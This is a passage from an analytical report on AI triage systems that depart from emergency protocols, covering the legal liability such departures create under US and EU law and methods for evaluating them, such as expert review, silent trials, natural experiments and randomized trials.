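**The AI follows the protocol and the patient is unharmed.** If the system tags the hoarse man green and his airway stays open, he has no injury and therefore no negligence claim against anyone, however risky the tag was.

**The AI follows the protocol and the patient is harmed.** This time his airway closes while he waits. The paramedic can cite START, her standing orders and any state immunity. Her position is weaker if she heard his voice and knew what it meant. It is weaker still under SALT or ESI, because neither requires the low category and assigning it would be her own judgment.

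If she was negligent, her employer is usually liable too, although state law often limits suits against a service run by a city or county. Hospitals are similarly liable for triage nurses, who are mostly employees. But many hospital doctors are independent contractors, and a patient can generally hold the hospital liable for a contractor's negligence only by showing that the hospital presented the doctor as its own.

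The developer will reply that its software did what the service ordered. The man's best answer is that the system received the words "hoarse" and "singed nostrils" and gave no warning. He could sue for negligence or bring a product liability claim, which doesn't require proof that the maker was careless. But Price, Gerke and Cohen found that most courts have hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software, apparently because it only advises a physician, who makes the decision.

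**The AI departs from the protocol and the patient is unharmed.** The system tags the patient red, and a doctor secures his airway in time. He has nothing to sue for, but another patient may have waited longer because of him. That patient would have to prove that the defendant breached a duty to them and that the wait probably caused their injury.

In the earlier example of two ambulances, waiting cut patient A's chance of survival from 90 to 50 percent and patient B's from 40 to 35 percent. Of 100 patients like A who wait, 50 die, and 40 of those would have lived if they had gone first. A's family can therefore show that the wait probably caused the death, which is the usual test for causation. Of 100 patients like B who wait, 65 die, and only 5 of those would have lived. B's family can't meet the test, although some states compensate families for a lost chance of survival. The test thus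 favours sending A first, as the Sacco method does, but a court will seldom have such figures.

**The AI departs from the protocol and the patient is harmed.** The worst case for the defendants is a downward departure, in which the system moves a red casualty to yellow and the casualty bleeds to death. The family can then use the protocol as evidence, because a paramedic who accepted the change gave nonstandard care. The service has to explain why it let software overrule its own standing orders, and the family may argue that the service chose the system carelessly. On that theory, a hospital buying an AI would have duties like those it has when it appoints a doctor, such as checking for past errors. Price, Gerke and Cohen think courts may decide that the comparison with a doctor goes too far.

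If the system acted alone, there may be no negligent employee for whom the service is liable, so claims about the product or the service's choice of it matter more. The developer also loses its main defense, that a clinician made the decision. According to CalMatters, California law already prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

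Federal approval seldom protects the developer from state lawsuits over a device's safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that manufacturers are largely immune from such lawsuits if the device has passed the strictest review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused that protection for a device the FDA cleared only because it resembled an older one. Almost all medical AI available in 2024 had reached the market through the easier route.

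Physicians and hospitals carry most of the liability by default, but a vendor's contract may shift it before a case reaches court (Medical Economics, 2025). Digital Diagnostics, which sells an AI that detects diabetic eye disease, accepts liability for injuries from its system and carries malpractice insurance. A hospital could ask the same of a developer that wants its triage system to be free to depart from the protocol.

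### How mock jurors judge clinicians

Jurors may tolerate AI's departures from protocol more than legal doctrine suggests. In an online experiment, Kevin Tobia and colleagues had 2,000 US adults each read about a physician who received an AI's advice on a drug dose (Medical Xpress, 2021). The advice was standard or nonstandard, the physician accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed in every version.

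Participants judged physicians who accepted standard advice more favourably than those who rejected it. Healthcare IT News reports that rejecting nonstandard advice did not appear to reduce physicians' risk of liability. Participants seemed to think a physician could reasonably follow either the usual practice or the AI. So a jury might forgive a paramedic who followed an AI's mistaken advice to depart from protocol, although she is probably liable under legal doctrine.

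Real litigation differs from this study because experts testify about the standard of care, jurors discuss the case together, and most disputes settle or end with a judge's ruling before a jury decides them. The participants also judged a drug dose, not a choice between patients with a written protocol in evidence.

Experiments on radiologist liability suggest that ignoring an AI carries legal risk. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) summarizes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which potential jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a finding on a scan. They blamed the radiologist more when the AI had caught the finding than when the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI made mistakes reduced the blame.

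Bernstein's team published another experiment with mock jurors in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding much worse. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, before and after seeing the AI's result, than when the radiologist had read it once. As Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains, how a clinician works with the AI affects how much blame they get.

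These results complicate the most cautious design for triage AI, which keeps START's tag and attaches a warning. If the paramedic leaves the man green and his airway closes, his lawyer can show the jury the warning she ignored, a record that would not exist without the AI. The developer, by contrast, has an incentive to issue warnings, because they are its best defence against a failure-to-warn claim. It may therefore flag far too many patients, and each flag slightly increases the paramedic's legal risk. Choosing a category before she sees the AI's, as in the double reading, might protect her if she has time.

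### The duty to screen emergency patients

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 (EMTALA) gives hospitals a further reason to be consistent. It applies to hospitals that have an emergency department and accept Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. These hospitals must give everyone who comes to the department for care an appropriate screening examination to find out whether they have an emergency.

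Federal courts generally take an "appropriate" examination to mean the one the hospital usually gives patients with similar symptoms. In *Repp v. Anadarko Municipal Hospital* (1994), an appeals court said that a hospital breaks the law when it departs from its own standard procedures in more than trivial ways. A patient can sue the hospital under the act but not the individual doctor.

Triage only decides the order in which patients get the screening examination, so it doesn't count as the examination itself. But that order determines how long patients wait, and in *Correa v. Hospital San Francisco* (1995) another appeals court accepted that an extreme, unjustified delay can amount to a refusal to screen.

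A hospital's policy might be to give every patient with chest pain an electrocardiogram within ten minutes. If its AI skips the test for one patient because the pain sounds muscular, the hospital may have violated the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA), even if many doctors would have agreed with the AI. If the policy is poor and the AI applies it to everyone, the hospital has probably complied with the act, although it could still face a malpractice claim. Compliance depends on treating similar patients alike, whether or not the treatment is good. The act does little to discourage an AI from doing more than the policy requires, since a patient who gets more than the usual examination has no grounds for complaint under it.

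A hospital could adopt the AI's assessment as its standard procedure, and the AI would then no longer be departing from protocol. But the system would have to treat similar patients alike. The language models that changed their choice when a record described someone as a frequent visitor would have trouble doing so, and a lawyer could show this by running the same case with and without that description.

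After a disaster, the federal health department can waive penalties for sending patients elsewhere for screening or transferring them before they are stable. The waiver usually lasts 72 hours from when the hospital activates its disaster plan. It allows the hospital to move patients, but doesn't authorize an AI to decide which of them get the usual examination.

### Immunity in declared emergencies

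State emergency laws protect clinicians when a disaster prevents them from giving normal care, but the conditions vary. Virginia protects a healthcare provider if the emergency left too few resources for the usual level of care, unless the provider was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct. If an AI wrongly gives a patient low priority while beds are free, the shortage didn't cause the error, so this protection probably doesn't apply.

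Legislatures can also withdraw this protection. New York gave hospitals and health professionals broad immunity in April 2020, narrowed it that August and repealed it a year after it began. Laws like these usually name clinicians and healthcare facilities, so an AI developer may have no protection even when its customers do.

Some immunity laws protect clinicians who act in good faith, which does not strictly require following a protocol. A medic who accepts an AI's departure from protocol because the AI identified a real danger can honestly claim good faith. If the state has declared that crisis standards apply, following its published rules makes good faith much easier to prove. A medic whose AI replaced the priorities in those rules with different ones would have a hard time explaining why.

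The federal Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) of 2005 gives wider protection for a narrower set of activities. After the health secretary issues a declaration about a threat such as a pandemic, the act blocks most claims for losses connected with the use of covered drugs, vaccines and devices. The main exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Both manufacturers and clinicians can qualify for protection.

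The act doesn't cover triage in general, so it wouldn't apply after an ordinary building fire, but it could apply when ventilators are scarce. In December 2020, the health department amended its COVID-19 declaration to say that the immunity can cover giving a scarce product to one patient instead of another, particularly when the choice follows a public health authority's directive. An AI that allocates ventilators by the state's published rules would fit that description well. An AI that departs from those rules might still be covered, but its users would have a weaker argument. The software would count as a covered device only if it met the act's conditions, including suitable FDA authorization.

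### The FDA and state laws

Federal law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets all four conditions set out in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or continuous signals. It must work with ordinary medical information, advise health professionals without replacing their judgment, and let them review the basis of the advice for themselves.

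Triage software will usually fail the last condition. The FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision doesn't qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The agency also warns that people rely more on automated suggestions in urgent situations. Its examples of regulated software include an alarm for sepsis and an algorithm that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. Software that recommends care for chronic back pain may not be regulated, but the agency would regulate the same software for back pain after an accident.

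The National Law Review noted that the 6 January 2026 version of the guidance removed most of the language that made urgent software automatically fail the third condition. The 29 January version deleted a leftover reference. Neither change exempts triage software, because the fourth condition still excludes it. An autonomous system would also fail the third condition, and DARPA's robots, which monitor heartbeats with cameras and radar, would probably fail the first.

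Software gains no advantage under these conditions by following a protocol faithfully. A program that applies START perfectly still makes a time-critical recommendation, so it may need FDA oversight as much as a language model that departs from START. The guidance isn't binding, but a developer can't safely assume that copying an established protocol exempts its software from the rules. Fidelity probably makes the evidence easier to gather, though, because the developer can specify every correct answer in advance.

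Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare by May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). At the state level, Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counts 33 bills that became law in 22 states in 2026, out of more than 280 introduced. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, *HB4804*, would prohibit triage decisions that rely solely on AI.

California came close to enacting Assembly Bill 2575, which would have let workers who provide direct patient care override AI decision-support software without punishment. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that the clinician should have overridden a bad recommendation. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), workers would also have received a written explanation of the software their employer gave them.

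On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected workers who overrode an algorithm. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* had objected that hospitals could not have acted against a worker even when an override harmed a patient. Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, replied in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine* that nurses would still have had to follow the standard of care. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out that Newsom signed a separate bill, AB 1979, which keeps professional judgment with the clinician. California nurses therefore remain responsible for their judgment without the protections AB 2575 would have given them.

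A right to override AI favours the clinician's judgment, whether or not that judgment follows the protocol. It lets a paramedic depart from START when the AI follows it, and follow START when the AI departs from it. This is sensible where clinicians improve on the AI, but a problem where they override it too often, as some nurses did in Taylor's study.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use in Annex III, point 5(d). The wording is awkward, referring to setting priorities "in the dispatching of" triage systems, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) clarify it with examples. Software that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no diagnosis, as is software that helps a human call-taker judge how severe an emergency is. A tool that only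 transcribes an emergency call and picks out keywords is not high-risk.

By that reasoning, a system would still be high-risk if a language model extracted START's five findings and code assigned the tag, because the system as a whole sets priorities. The classification depends on the software's purpose, so it applies whether the system follows the protocol or departs from it.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, described in the National Law Review, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. This second group includes triage software that qualifies as a medical device and needs a safety assessment by an outside body, so that software may have eight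 months longer to comply than triage systems listed in Annex III.

Once the duties apply, developers will have to manage risks, keep records and design the system so that a person can disregard or reverse its output. These requirements make an unsupervised departure from a protocol harder to justify than one a clinician can stop, but they don't cover when the AI should follow the protocol.

A separate EU law may give developers a stronger reason to allow departures. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its developer was careless. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the product was defective if the claimant shows that this is likely.

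Under the directive, courts ask whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and common practice among clinicians is only one factor. The hoarse man could argue that people expect a system that can interpret the word "hoarse" to act on it. The developer has a defence if the law itself required the defective feature, but an ambulance service's choice of START would rarely be a legal requirement. Copying a protocol could therefore protect a European developer less than it protects an American paramedic.

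### Whether the law favours fidelity too much

Liability does discourage departures that lower a patient's priority. A patient harmed by one is easy to identify, the protocol supports their claim, and emergency immunity may not apply. This deterrence is often good, since lowering someone's priority required between 67 and 91 percent confidence in the earlier examples. But in a disaster, it will also deter some correct downgrades when the freed bed could save someone else.

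The incentives are less clear for upward departures, and they may favour departing. If a man is left in the green category after a warning about his airway, he has a recognizable injury and a record of who ignored the warning. If the system upgrades thirty people like him, somebody else may die waiting for a bed, but that person's family may never find out why the wait was so long. Fear of lawsuits could therefore lead to overtriage. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for triage AI, and immunity for ambulance crews may weaken it.

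A hospital also has to consider its total liability. Price, Gerke and Cohen imagine 150 injuries for which physicians, the hospital and developers share liability equally, so the hospital is liable for 50. Adopting an AI then makes the hospital liable for its physicians' share too. If the AI prevents 60 percent of the injuries, 60 remain and the hospital is liable for 40, fewer than before. If the AI prevents 40 percent, 90 remain and the hospital is liable for 60, which gives it a financial reason to reject a system that prevents 60 injuries. The hospital breaks even at a 50 percent reduction, so a system whose departures from protocol help patients moderately may leave the hospital worse off unless the developer accepts part of the risk.

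An ambulance service can remove much of the conflict by changing its standing orders. If the medical director adds a rule that anyone with a hoarse voice after an indoor fire needs an early airway check, an AI that recommends one is following the protocol, and a paramedic who ignores the recommendation is departing from it. A situation the orders don't cover, such as the closed bridge, still leaves the paramedic exposed to liability unless the orders also specify who may approve an exception and how quickly that person must answer.

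## How to tell a justified departure from an error

Suppose an AI system overrides START and tags the hoarse man red. A doctor inserts a breathing tube, and he goes home a week later. The ambulance service can't tell from this outcome whether the override saved his life. If he had kept his green tag, his airway might have closed while he waited, or the swelling might have gone down by itself.

### The outcome nobody sees

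Let *Y*₀ be a casualty's outcome under the protocol's tag and *Y*₁ the outcome under the system's tag, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. The departure changes the outcome by *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, but each casualty gets only one tag, so nobody observes both values. If the system departs from the protocol by giving a casualty a red tag and he survives, *Y*₁ is 1. The departure saved him if *Y*₀ is 0, but if *Y*₀ is also 1, it made no difference to him and may have taken a bed from someone else. If he dies, we likewise can't tell whether he would have survived under the protocol's tag.

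Treatment also changes the outcome that researchers measure. If they count an upgrade as correct when the patient received a breathing tube, an unnecessary upgrade may count as correct. A red tag brings a doctor sooner, and a cautious doctor may insert a tube that a doctor who saw the patient later would have found unnecessary. If they count an upgrade as correct only when the airway closed, the most useful upgrades are counted as false alarms, because timely treatment kept the airway open.

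A fair judgment of a departure therefore depends on what the system could have known at the time. In the earlier example, upgrading every hoarse survivor was right while beds were free, although only one in five had a closing airway. A reviewer who judged each upgrade by its result would record four errors for every success. Conversely, a system that downgrades a bleeding man because his notes call him a frequent visitor has made an error even if he survives by luck.

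Outcomes are more informative over many cases. If a system reports 20 percent confidence that each of 500 patients has a problem, and about 100 of them do, its confidence is well founded, although this doesn't show that acting on it helped anyone.

### One thousand casualties

Suppose a protocol and a model each tag the same 1,000 casualties, and someone knows the correct tag for each. The protocol tags 730 correctly and the model tags 800 correctly.

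| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Protocol right** | 650 | 80 |
| **Protocol wrong** | 150 | 120 |

If the service always follows the model, it corrects 150 of the protocol's errors and introduces 80 new ones, a net gain of 70 correct tags. If the model and the protocol also give the same wrong tag to each of the 120 casualties they both mis-sort, the service departs from the protocol 230 times, and 65 percent of those departures are right.

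Suppose the service adds a rule that accepts 100 of the 150 good departures and 20 of the 80 bad ones. It then makes only 120 departures, 83 percent of them right, and gains a net 80 correct tags, ten more than if it always followed the model.

We can't learn any of this from the two headline accuracies, 73 and 80 percent. They are also consistent with a model that corrects 70 of the protocol's errors and makes none of its own, and with one that corrects 270 and makes 200. Both models would gain 70 correct tags, but hardly any hospital would consider them equally safe. So we need to know the model's accuracy on the cases where it disagrees with the protocol, which a benchmark can't measure if it marks every departure wrong.

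Even this figure needs to be weighted by harm. Under the earlier figures for free beds, a correct upgrade gains 0.30 expected survivors and a wrong one loses 0.03, while a correct downgrade gains 0.03 and a wrong one loses 0.30. If all 120 departures are upgrades, the rule gains 29.4 expected survivors. If all are downgrades, it loses 3, even though the number of correct tags still rises by 80.

In real life nobody has the answer key. Each of the following methods replaces it with something imperfect.

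### Expert review of the disagreements

The method that takes the least work is to show the disputed cases to experts who don't know which tag came from the protocol and which from the model. Cases with identical tags can't affect the comparison, so experts need to review only 230 of the 1,000 casualties. Reviewing some cases where the tags match is still worthwhile, to find errors that the protocol and the model share.

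Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, used this design at a hospital in Riyadh. Physicians triaged about 140 patients on a five-level Canadian scale, and ChatGPT (GPT-4) assigned levels from short descriptions. The physicians and ChatGPT agreed on 86 percent of patients. A senior consultant who knew neither answer then judged the rest.

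The published tables list 21 disagreements but show 13 correct answers for the physicians and 9 for ChatGPT, a total of 22. The figures would add up if the physicians and ChatGPT had in fact agreed on one of the 21 patients. On the other 20, the physicians were right 12 times and ChatGPT 8 times. By this measure, always following ChatGPT would have led to more errors than relying on the physicians, even though the two agreed 86 percent of the time.

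Readers can also work out the direction of each disagreement from the tables. ChatGPT assigned a more urgent level than the physician to eight patients, and the consultant agreed with it once. It assigned a less urgent level to twelve, and the consultant agreed with it seven times. A rule that let ChatGPT raise priorities but never lower them would have accepted seven mistakes and one correction. Twenty patients and an old model are no basis for allowing downgrades, and a mistaken upgrade usually does less harm than a mistaken downgrade. But a hospital should check which of a model's departures are justified before assuming that the upgrades are.

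Reviewers who know how a case ended will find that knowledge hard to ignore. Wong withheld later events from the expert nurses in Hong Kong, and withheld the triage category and the model's answer from the staff who coded patients' outcomes. Assessing decisions separately from outcomes is good practice, because a reasonable decision can still turn out badly.

Experts can also make the same mistake. If few of them know what hoarseness means after a fire, they will mark the man's upgrade as an error. They also work from notes, so they can't credit a model for using information nobody wrote down.

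### Simulating both choices

A computer simulation can give the same casualty both the protocol's tag and the AI's, which no hospital can do. Veenhuis and colleagues came close to this in their work on battlefield casualties. After software had tagged each casualty, their simulator applied the treatments that the protocol called for and ran for another 45 minutes. They report how well the language model's tags matched each protocol's, but not how many casualties survived under each tag. What happened to the casualties in those 45 minutes could show whether a departure from the protocol was justified.

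To test the hoarse man's upgrade, researchers would simulate his case twice, with a doctor arriving after ten minutes and after two hours. The result depends on how fast the programmers assumed his airway would swell. If they assumed that swelling always closes the airway within an hour, the upgrade will always lead to a better simulated outcome. A simulation is therefore most useful for finding out which assumptions matter. If the upgrade helps at every plausible speed of swelling, the exact speed is unimportant, but if it helps only at the fastest speeds, researchers need better data on burned airways.

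Researchers can also simulate the ambulances and beds to count how many patients an upgrade delays. Hupert's simulation of overtriage did this, but critics questioned whether it resembled real incidents.

### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, the system processes real patients as they arrive, but the staff never see its answers. *The silent trial* describes such a trial of a model that uses scans to detect blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUC had been 0.90 in development but was 0.50 on new patients, no better than chance, so relying on it could have harmed them. The researchers traced the drop to differences in patients' ages and in which kidney was affected, and to a new image format. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91.

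Nover and colleagues' comparison of nurses and a model at Mount Sinai resembles a silent trial of triage. But they didn't test the model as a live part of the triage system, so they could have missed practical faults such as a vital sign that reaches the computer ten minutes late.

Testing a system silently, without acting on its output, is especially useful when the system departs from a protocol. If it would have upgraded the hoarse man, he still keeps his green tag, and the service can see what happens to him under it, which a live upgrade would have prevented. If his airway closes, there was good reason to upgrade him, though this doesn't prove that a red tag would have saved him.

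Silent running can build a reasonable case for upgrades, but it leaves downgrades almost untested. If the silent system would have moved a red casualty to yellow, she is treated as red anyway. Her recovery could mean either that she never needed urgent care or that the urgent care worked.

Silent testing also has an ethical limit. If the system reports a 95 percent chance that a green-tagged patient is about to stop breathing, someone should be told. A service needs to decide beforehand which warnings it will pass on to staff, and it then has to exclude the patients those warnings concern from the comparison.

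### Comparing clinicians with different habits

Triage nurses differ in how readily they assign a high priority, and patients usually can't choose their nurse. If chance decides which nurse a patient sees, researchers can compare the patients of strict and lenient nurses much as they would compare groups in a trial.

Woodworth and Holmes, in *Just a Minute*, applied this idea to 187,149 visits at a large American emergency department. They classified nurses as strict or lenient by the levels they gave to patients with sprained ankles, which vary little in urgency, and then compared all the patients each group had triaged. In this comparison, an extra hour of waiting raised the cost of care by about 30 percent for patients on the border between ESI levels 1 and 2, and by about 21 percent for those between levels 2 and 3. A simple comparison had suggested that each extra hour reduced costs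 by 8 percent, because the sickest patients are seen soonest and cost the most.

The method divides the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the difference in their waits:

effect of an hour's wait = (*C*ₛ − *C*ₗ) / (*W*ₛ − *W*ₗ)

where *C* is the average logarithm of cost, *W* is the average wait in hours, and the subscripts stand for strict and lenient nurses. At the border between levels 2 and 3, strict nurses added only 0.15 hours, or nine minutes. An effect of 21 percent an hour therefore rests on a cost difference of about 3 percent, and a small flaw in the comparison could matter a good deal.

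Woodworth and Holmes assume that a nurse affects patients only through their wait, which may be wrong. Chan and Gruber (2019), in *Triage Judgments in the Emergency Department*, studied about 11 million visits in the US veterans' health system and found that triage nurses affect mortality, by about 20 percent for each standard deviation between nurses. They attribute the effect to waiting times and to the ESI level, from which the doctor learns how ill the nurse thinks the patient is. If doctors act on that level, some of the effect that Woodworth and Holmes ascribe to waiting comes from the level itself.

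*Provider Discretion and Variation in Resource Allocation* extends this work to 108 emergency departments and reports a surprisingly high rate of "inversions", in which sicker patients wait longer than healthier ones. It measures sickness both by the information available beforehand and by later outcomes. Only the first measure can show that a nurse made an avoidable error, because the nurse could not have known the later outcomes.

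Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, come closest to asking whether a departure was justified. They used an algorithm's estimate of each patient's heart attack risk to find cases where doctors' testing decisions didn't fit the risk, then used outcomes to judge whether the doctors had made mistakes or had information the algorithm lacked. By comparing triage teams that tested more patients with teams that tested fewer, they found that extra testing greatly reduced later harm, but only among patients the algorithm rated as high-risk. So doctors who left those patients untested were mostly making errors, not acting on better information.

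The same approach can vindicate people who appear to break a rule. *Discretion in Clinical Decision Making* (Boone, 2025) examined blood pressure records for 619,907 patients in Chile, where a reading of 140/90 leads to a diagnosis of hypertension. Clinicians recorded up to 62 percent of the readings expected just above that threshold as just below it. Boone compared clinics that did this more and less often, and found that the affected patients had a lower risk of heart disease and stroke. The clinicians seem to have been discounting false positives, though an auditor might call the practice falsification.

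Practitioners' habits in trauma care vary enough to make such comparisons possible. *Association of practitioner interfacility triage performance* covers 124,008 severely injured patients, mostly elderly, who arrived at hospitals that were not trauma centres. It attributes 40.6 percent of the variation in undertriage to the individual practitioner, slightly more than to the hospital.

However, this method is informative only about borderline patients, whose priority depends on which nurse they meet. If every nurse would put the hoarse man at level 2, his case adds no information. The method also can't evaluate departures that no clinician makes, and a hospital may want an AI for those departures.

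### Reweighting past decisions

Hospitals already have records of patients whom staff upgraded and patients whom they didn't. Inverse-propensity weighting uses these records to estimate what would have happened under a different rule. For *n* past patients, the estimated average outcome under a new rule π is

*V*(π) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**[*A*ᵢ = π(*X*ᵢ)] *Y*ᵢ / *e*(*A*ᵢ | *X*ᵢ)

where *X*ᵢ is what staff knew about patient *i*, *A*ᵢ is the category they gave, *Y*ᵢ is the outcome, and *e*(*A*ᵢ | *X*ᵢ) is the probability that staff would give that category to such a patient. The term in bold equals 1 if the new rule would have chosen the same category and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore keeps only the patients whom staff happened to treat as the new rule would, and gives more weight to those whose treatment was unusual.

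Suppose 200 people have come out of fires with hoarse voices, 100 with mild signs and 100 with severe ones. Staff upgraded 10 of the mild group, all of whom did well, and 50 of the severe group, of whom 40 did well. The service wants to estimate what share would do well if it upgraded everyone. Each upgraded mild patient represents ten people in the mild group, and each upgraded severe patient represents two in the severe group, so the estimate is (10 × 10 + 40 × 2) / 200, or 90 percent. The rate among the patients staff did upgrade is lower, at 50 of 60 or 83 percent, because most of them were severe cases.

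The formula requires overlap, meaning that staff must sometimes have given each kind of patient the category that the new rule would choose. If they had upgraded only one mild patient, that patient would represent all 100, and the estimate would be 90 percent if the patient did well and 40 percent if not. If they had upgraded none, there would be no upgraded mild patients to weight.

The more closely a service follows its triage protocol, the less it can learn from its records about when to depart from it. A service that follows START perfectly gives every walking casualty a green tag, so its records contain no evidence about how those casualties would have fared with a different tag. One remedy is to assign tags at random in a few doubtful cases where experts consider either tag acceptable, so that the probability of each tag is known exactly.

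Staff must also have recorded everything that influenced both their choice and the outcome. If nurses upgraded patients who looked frightened but didn't record how those patients looked, the weights will be wrong. Abaluck and colleagues had to make a similar assumption about doctors prescribing blood thinners, and their later paper cast doubt on their first conclusion. No published evaluation of AI departures in triage seems to have used reweighting, which may be partly because there is too little overlap.

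### Randomized trials

Randomization removes the problem of unrecorded reasons. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two Swedish ambulance centres. The trial covered 1,245 occasions when at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. On about half of these occasions, chosen at random, the dispatcher saw which patient a machine learning model rated most at risk.

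Spangler and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient who proved to have the worst vital signs, or who tied for the worst. Dispatchers were right 68.3 percent of the time with the model and 62.5 percent without it, while choosing at random would have been right 55.7 percent of the time. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers warn that a different set of random numbers for filling in missing data could have changed that. They chose vital signs because the model had not been trained to predict them and crews measure them before most treatment begins, but a patient who waited longer may still have become sicker before the crew took the measurements.

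This model ranked patients within a priority level, where the protocol gave no order, so it did not depart from the protocol. But the dispatchers departed from the model's ranking in about 126 of 660 cases. Spangler and colleagues estimate that always following the model would have raised accuracy to 72.2 percent, or about 26 more correct decisions, so the dispatchers' departures did more harm than good on this measure. The example of 1,000 casualties uses the same calculation, except that there the machine departs instead of the people.

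A study described as randomized may still compare unequal groups. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, reports on 18,000 patients in Istanbul whom nurses triaged with an AI tool, ESI or the Manchester system, another five-level scale. Complications affected 4.4 percent of the AI group and 10.3 percent of the Manchester group. Boğa describes the patients as randomized but also calls the design observational. The groups differed in their mix of low- and high-risk patients, and Boğa accepts that they may have been unequal from the start. The study also excluded patients who needed immediate lifesaving treatment. Such a large difference in complications is more likely to reflect unequal groups than better triage by the AI tool.

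A trial that randomizes individual patients has a further weakness in triage, because patients compete for the same staff. Suppose the system upgrades ten patients, so that each is seen 30 minutes sooner, and ten patients in the comparison group each wait 30 minutes longer as a result. The measured benefit will be an hour per patient, although total waiting time hasn't changed.

A cluster-randomized trial avoids most of this by assigning whole hospitals, or whole weeks at each hospital, to one policy. Researchers then compare outcomes for everyone who came in, including people who lost a place to an upgraded patient. This design also prevents staff from repeating the randomization when they dislike the result. Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers did this after the first result denied them the model's advice.

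The price is size. Patients at one hospital resemble each other, so each adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of patients in each cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With 500 patients in each of 20 hospitals and ρ at 0.01, the factor is about 6, so 10,000 patients provide as much information as about 1,670 independent ones. Deaths are rare enough in most emergency departments that a useful trial would need many more.

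Nobody appears to have published a cluster-randomized trial of an AI system that departs from a triage protocol. Emergency departments could run one by holding the AI to the protocol in some weeks and allowing limited departures in others. Such a trial is hardly feasible for mass casualty incidents, which are too rare and too different from each other, so evidence for those will have to come from exercises, simulations and careful records.

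### What to record and when to stop

A service that allows departures should keep at least five facts about each one:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Protocol's tag | Green, at START's walking check |
| Chosen tag | Red |
| Reason | Hoarse voice and singed nostrils after an indoor fire |
| Confidence | 20 percent that the airway is closing |
| Outcome | What the doctor saw in the throat, the treatment given, and his condition after 24 hours |

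The system should store the first four before anyone knows the fifth, so that nobody can revise the reason afterwards. Confidence should be a number. Wong's system reports it as high, medium or low, which helps a nurse decide what to check but can't be compared with a 9 percent threshold. The outcome should include what the doctor found before treating the patient, because a swollen throat is evidence for the upgrade even if prompt treatment prevented any harm.

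The service needs the same record when the system disagrees with the protocol but keeps the protocol's tag. In the example of 1,000 casualties, the limited rule missed 50 good departures, and a log of departures alone would not show them.

The service should also decide in advance when to suspend departures. Suppose it expects five in six departures to be right, as in the example. It could have experts review the first 30 and suspend departures if ten or more are wrong. A system that is as good as expected would trigger this rule about 2 percent of the time, while one that is right only half the time would trigger it about 98 percent of the time. Checking after every case instead of once would cause more false alarms, so a service that checks often should require stronger evidence before suspending departures.

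A single event can justify a pause. If a patient dies after the AI lowers their priority, the service should stop downgrades until someone has reviewed the case, even though one death can't show that the decision was wrong. It should review deaths among patients who kept the protocol's tag just as carefully. Otherwise the system will look dangerous merely because people investigate only its departures from the protocol.

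The system should also be checked when it or its patients change. In the Swedish trial, a monitoring committee tracked how well the model's risk scores matched patients' vital signs, without looking at which trial group the patients were in. Early on, the committee suspected that the match was getting worse, and the researchers retrained the model. A new software version may depart from the protocol in different cases, so it should run silently before it can change any tags.

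These reviews can't happen during a disaster, because the outcomes aren't known in time. A stopping rule for the scene has to use what people can see immediately, such as clinicians reversing a third of the system's first fifteen departures, or red tags outnumbering the available beds. When the rule is triggered, the system should return to the protocol's tags and keep logging the ones it would have assigned.
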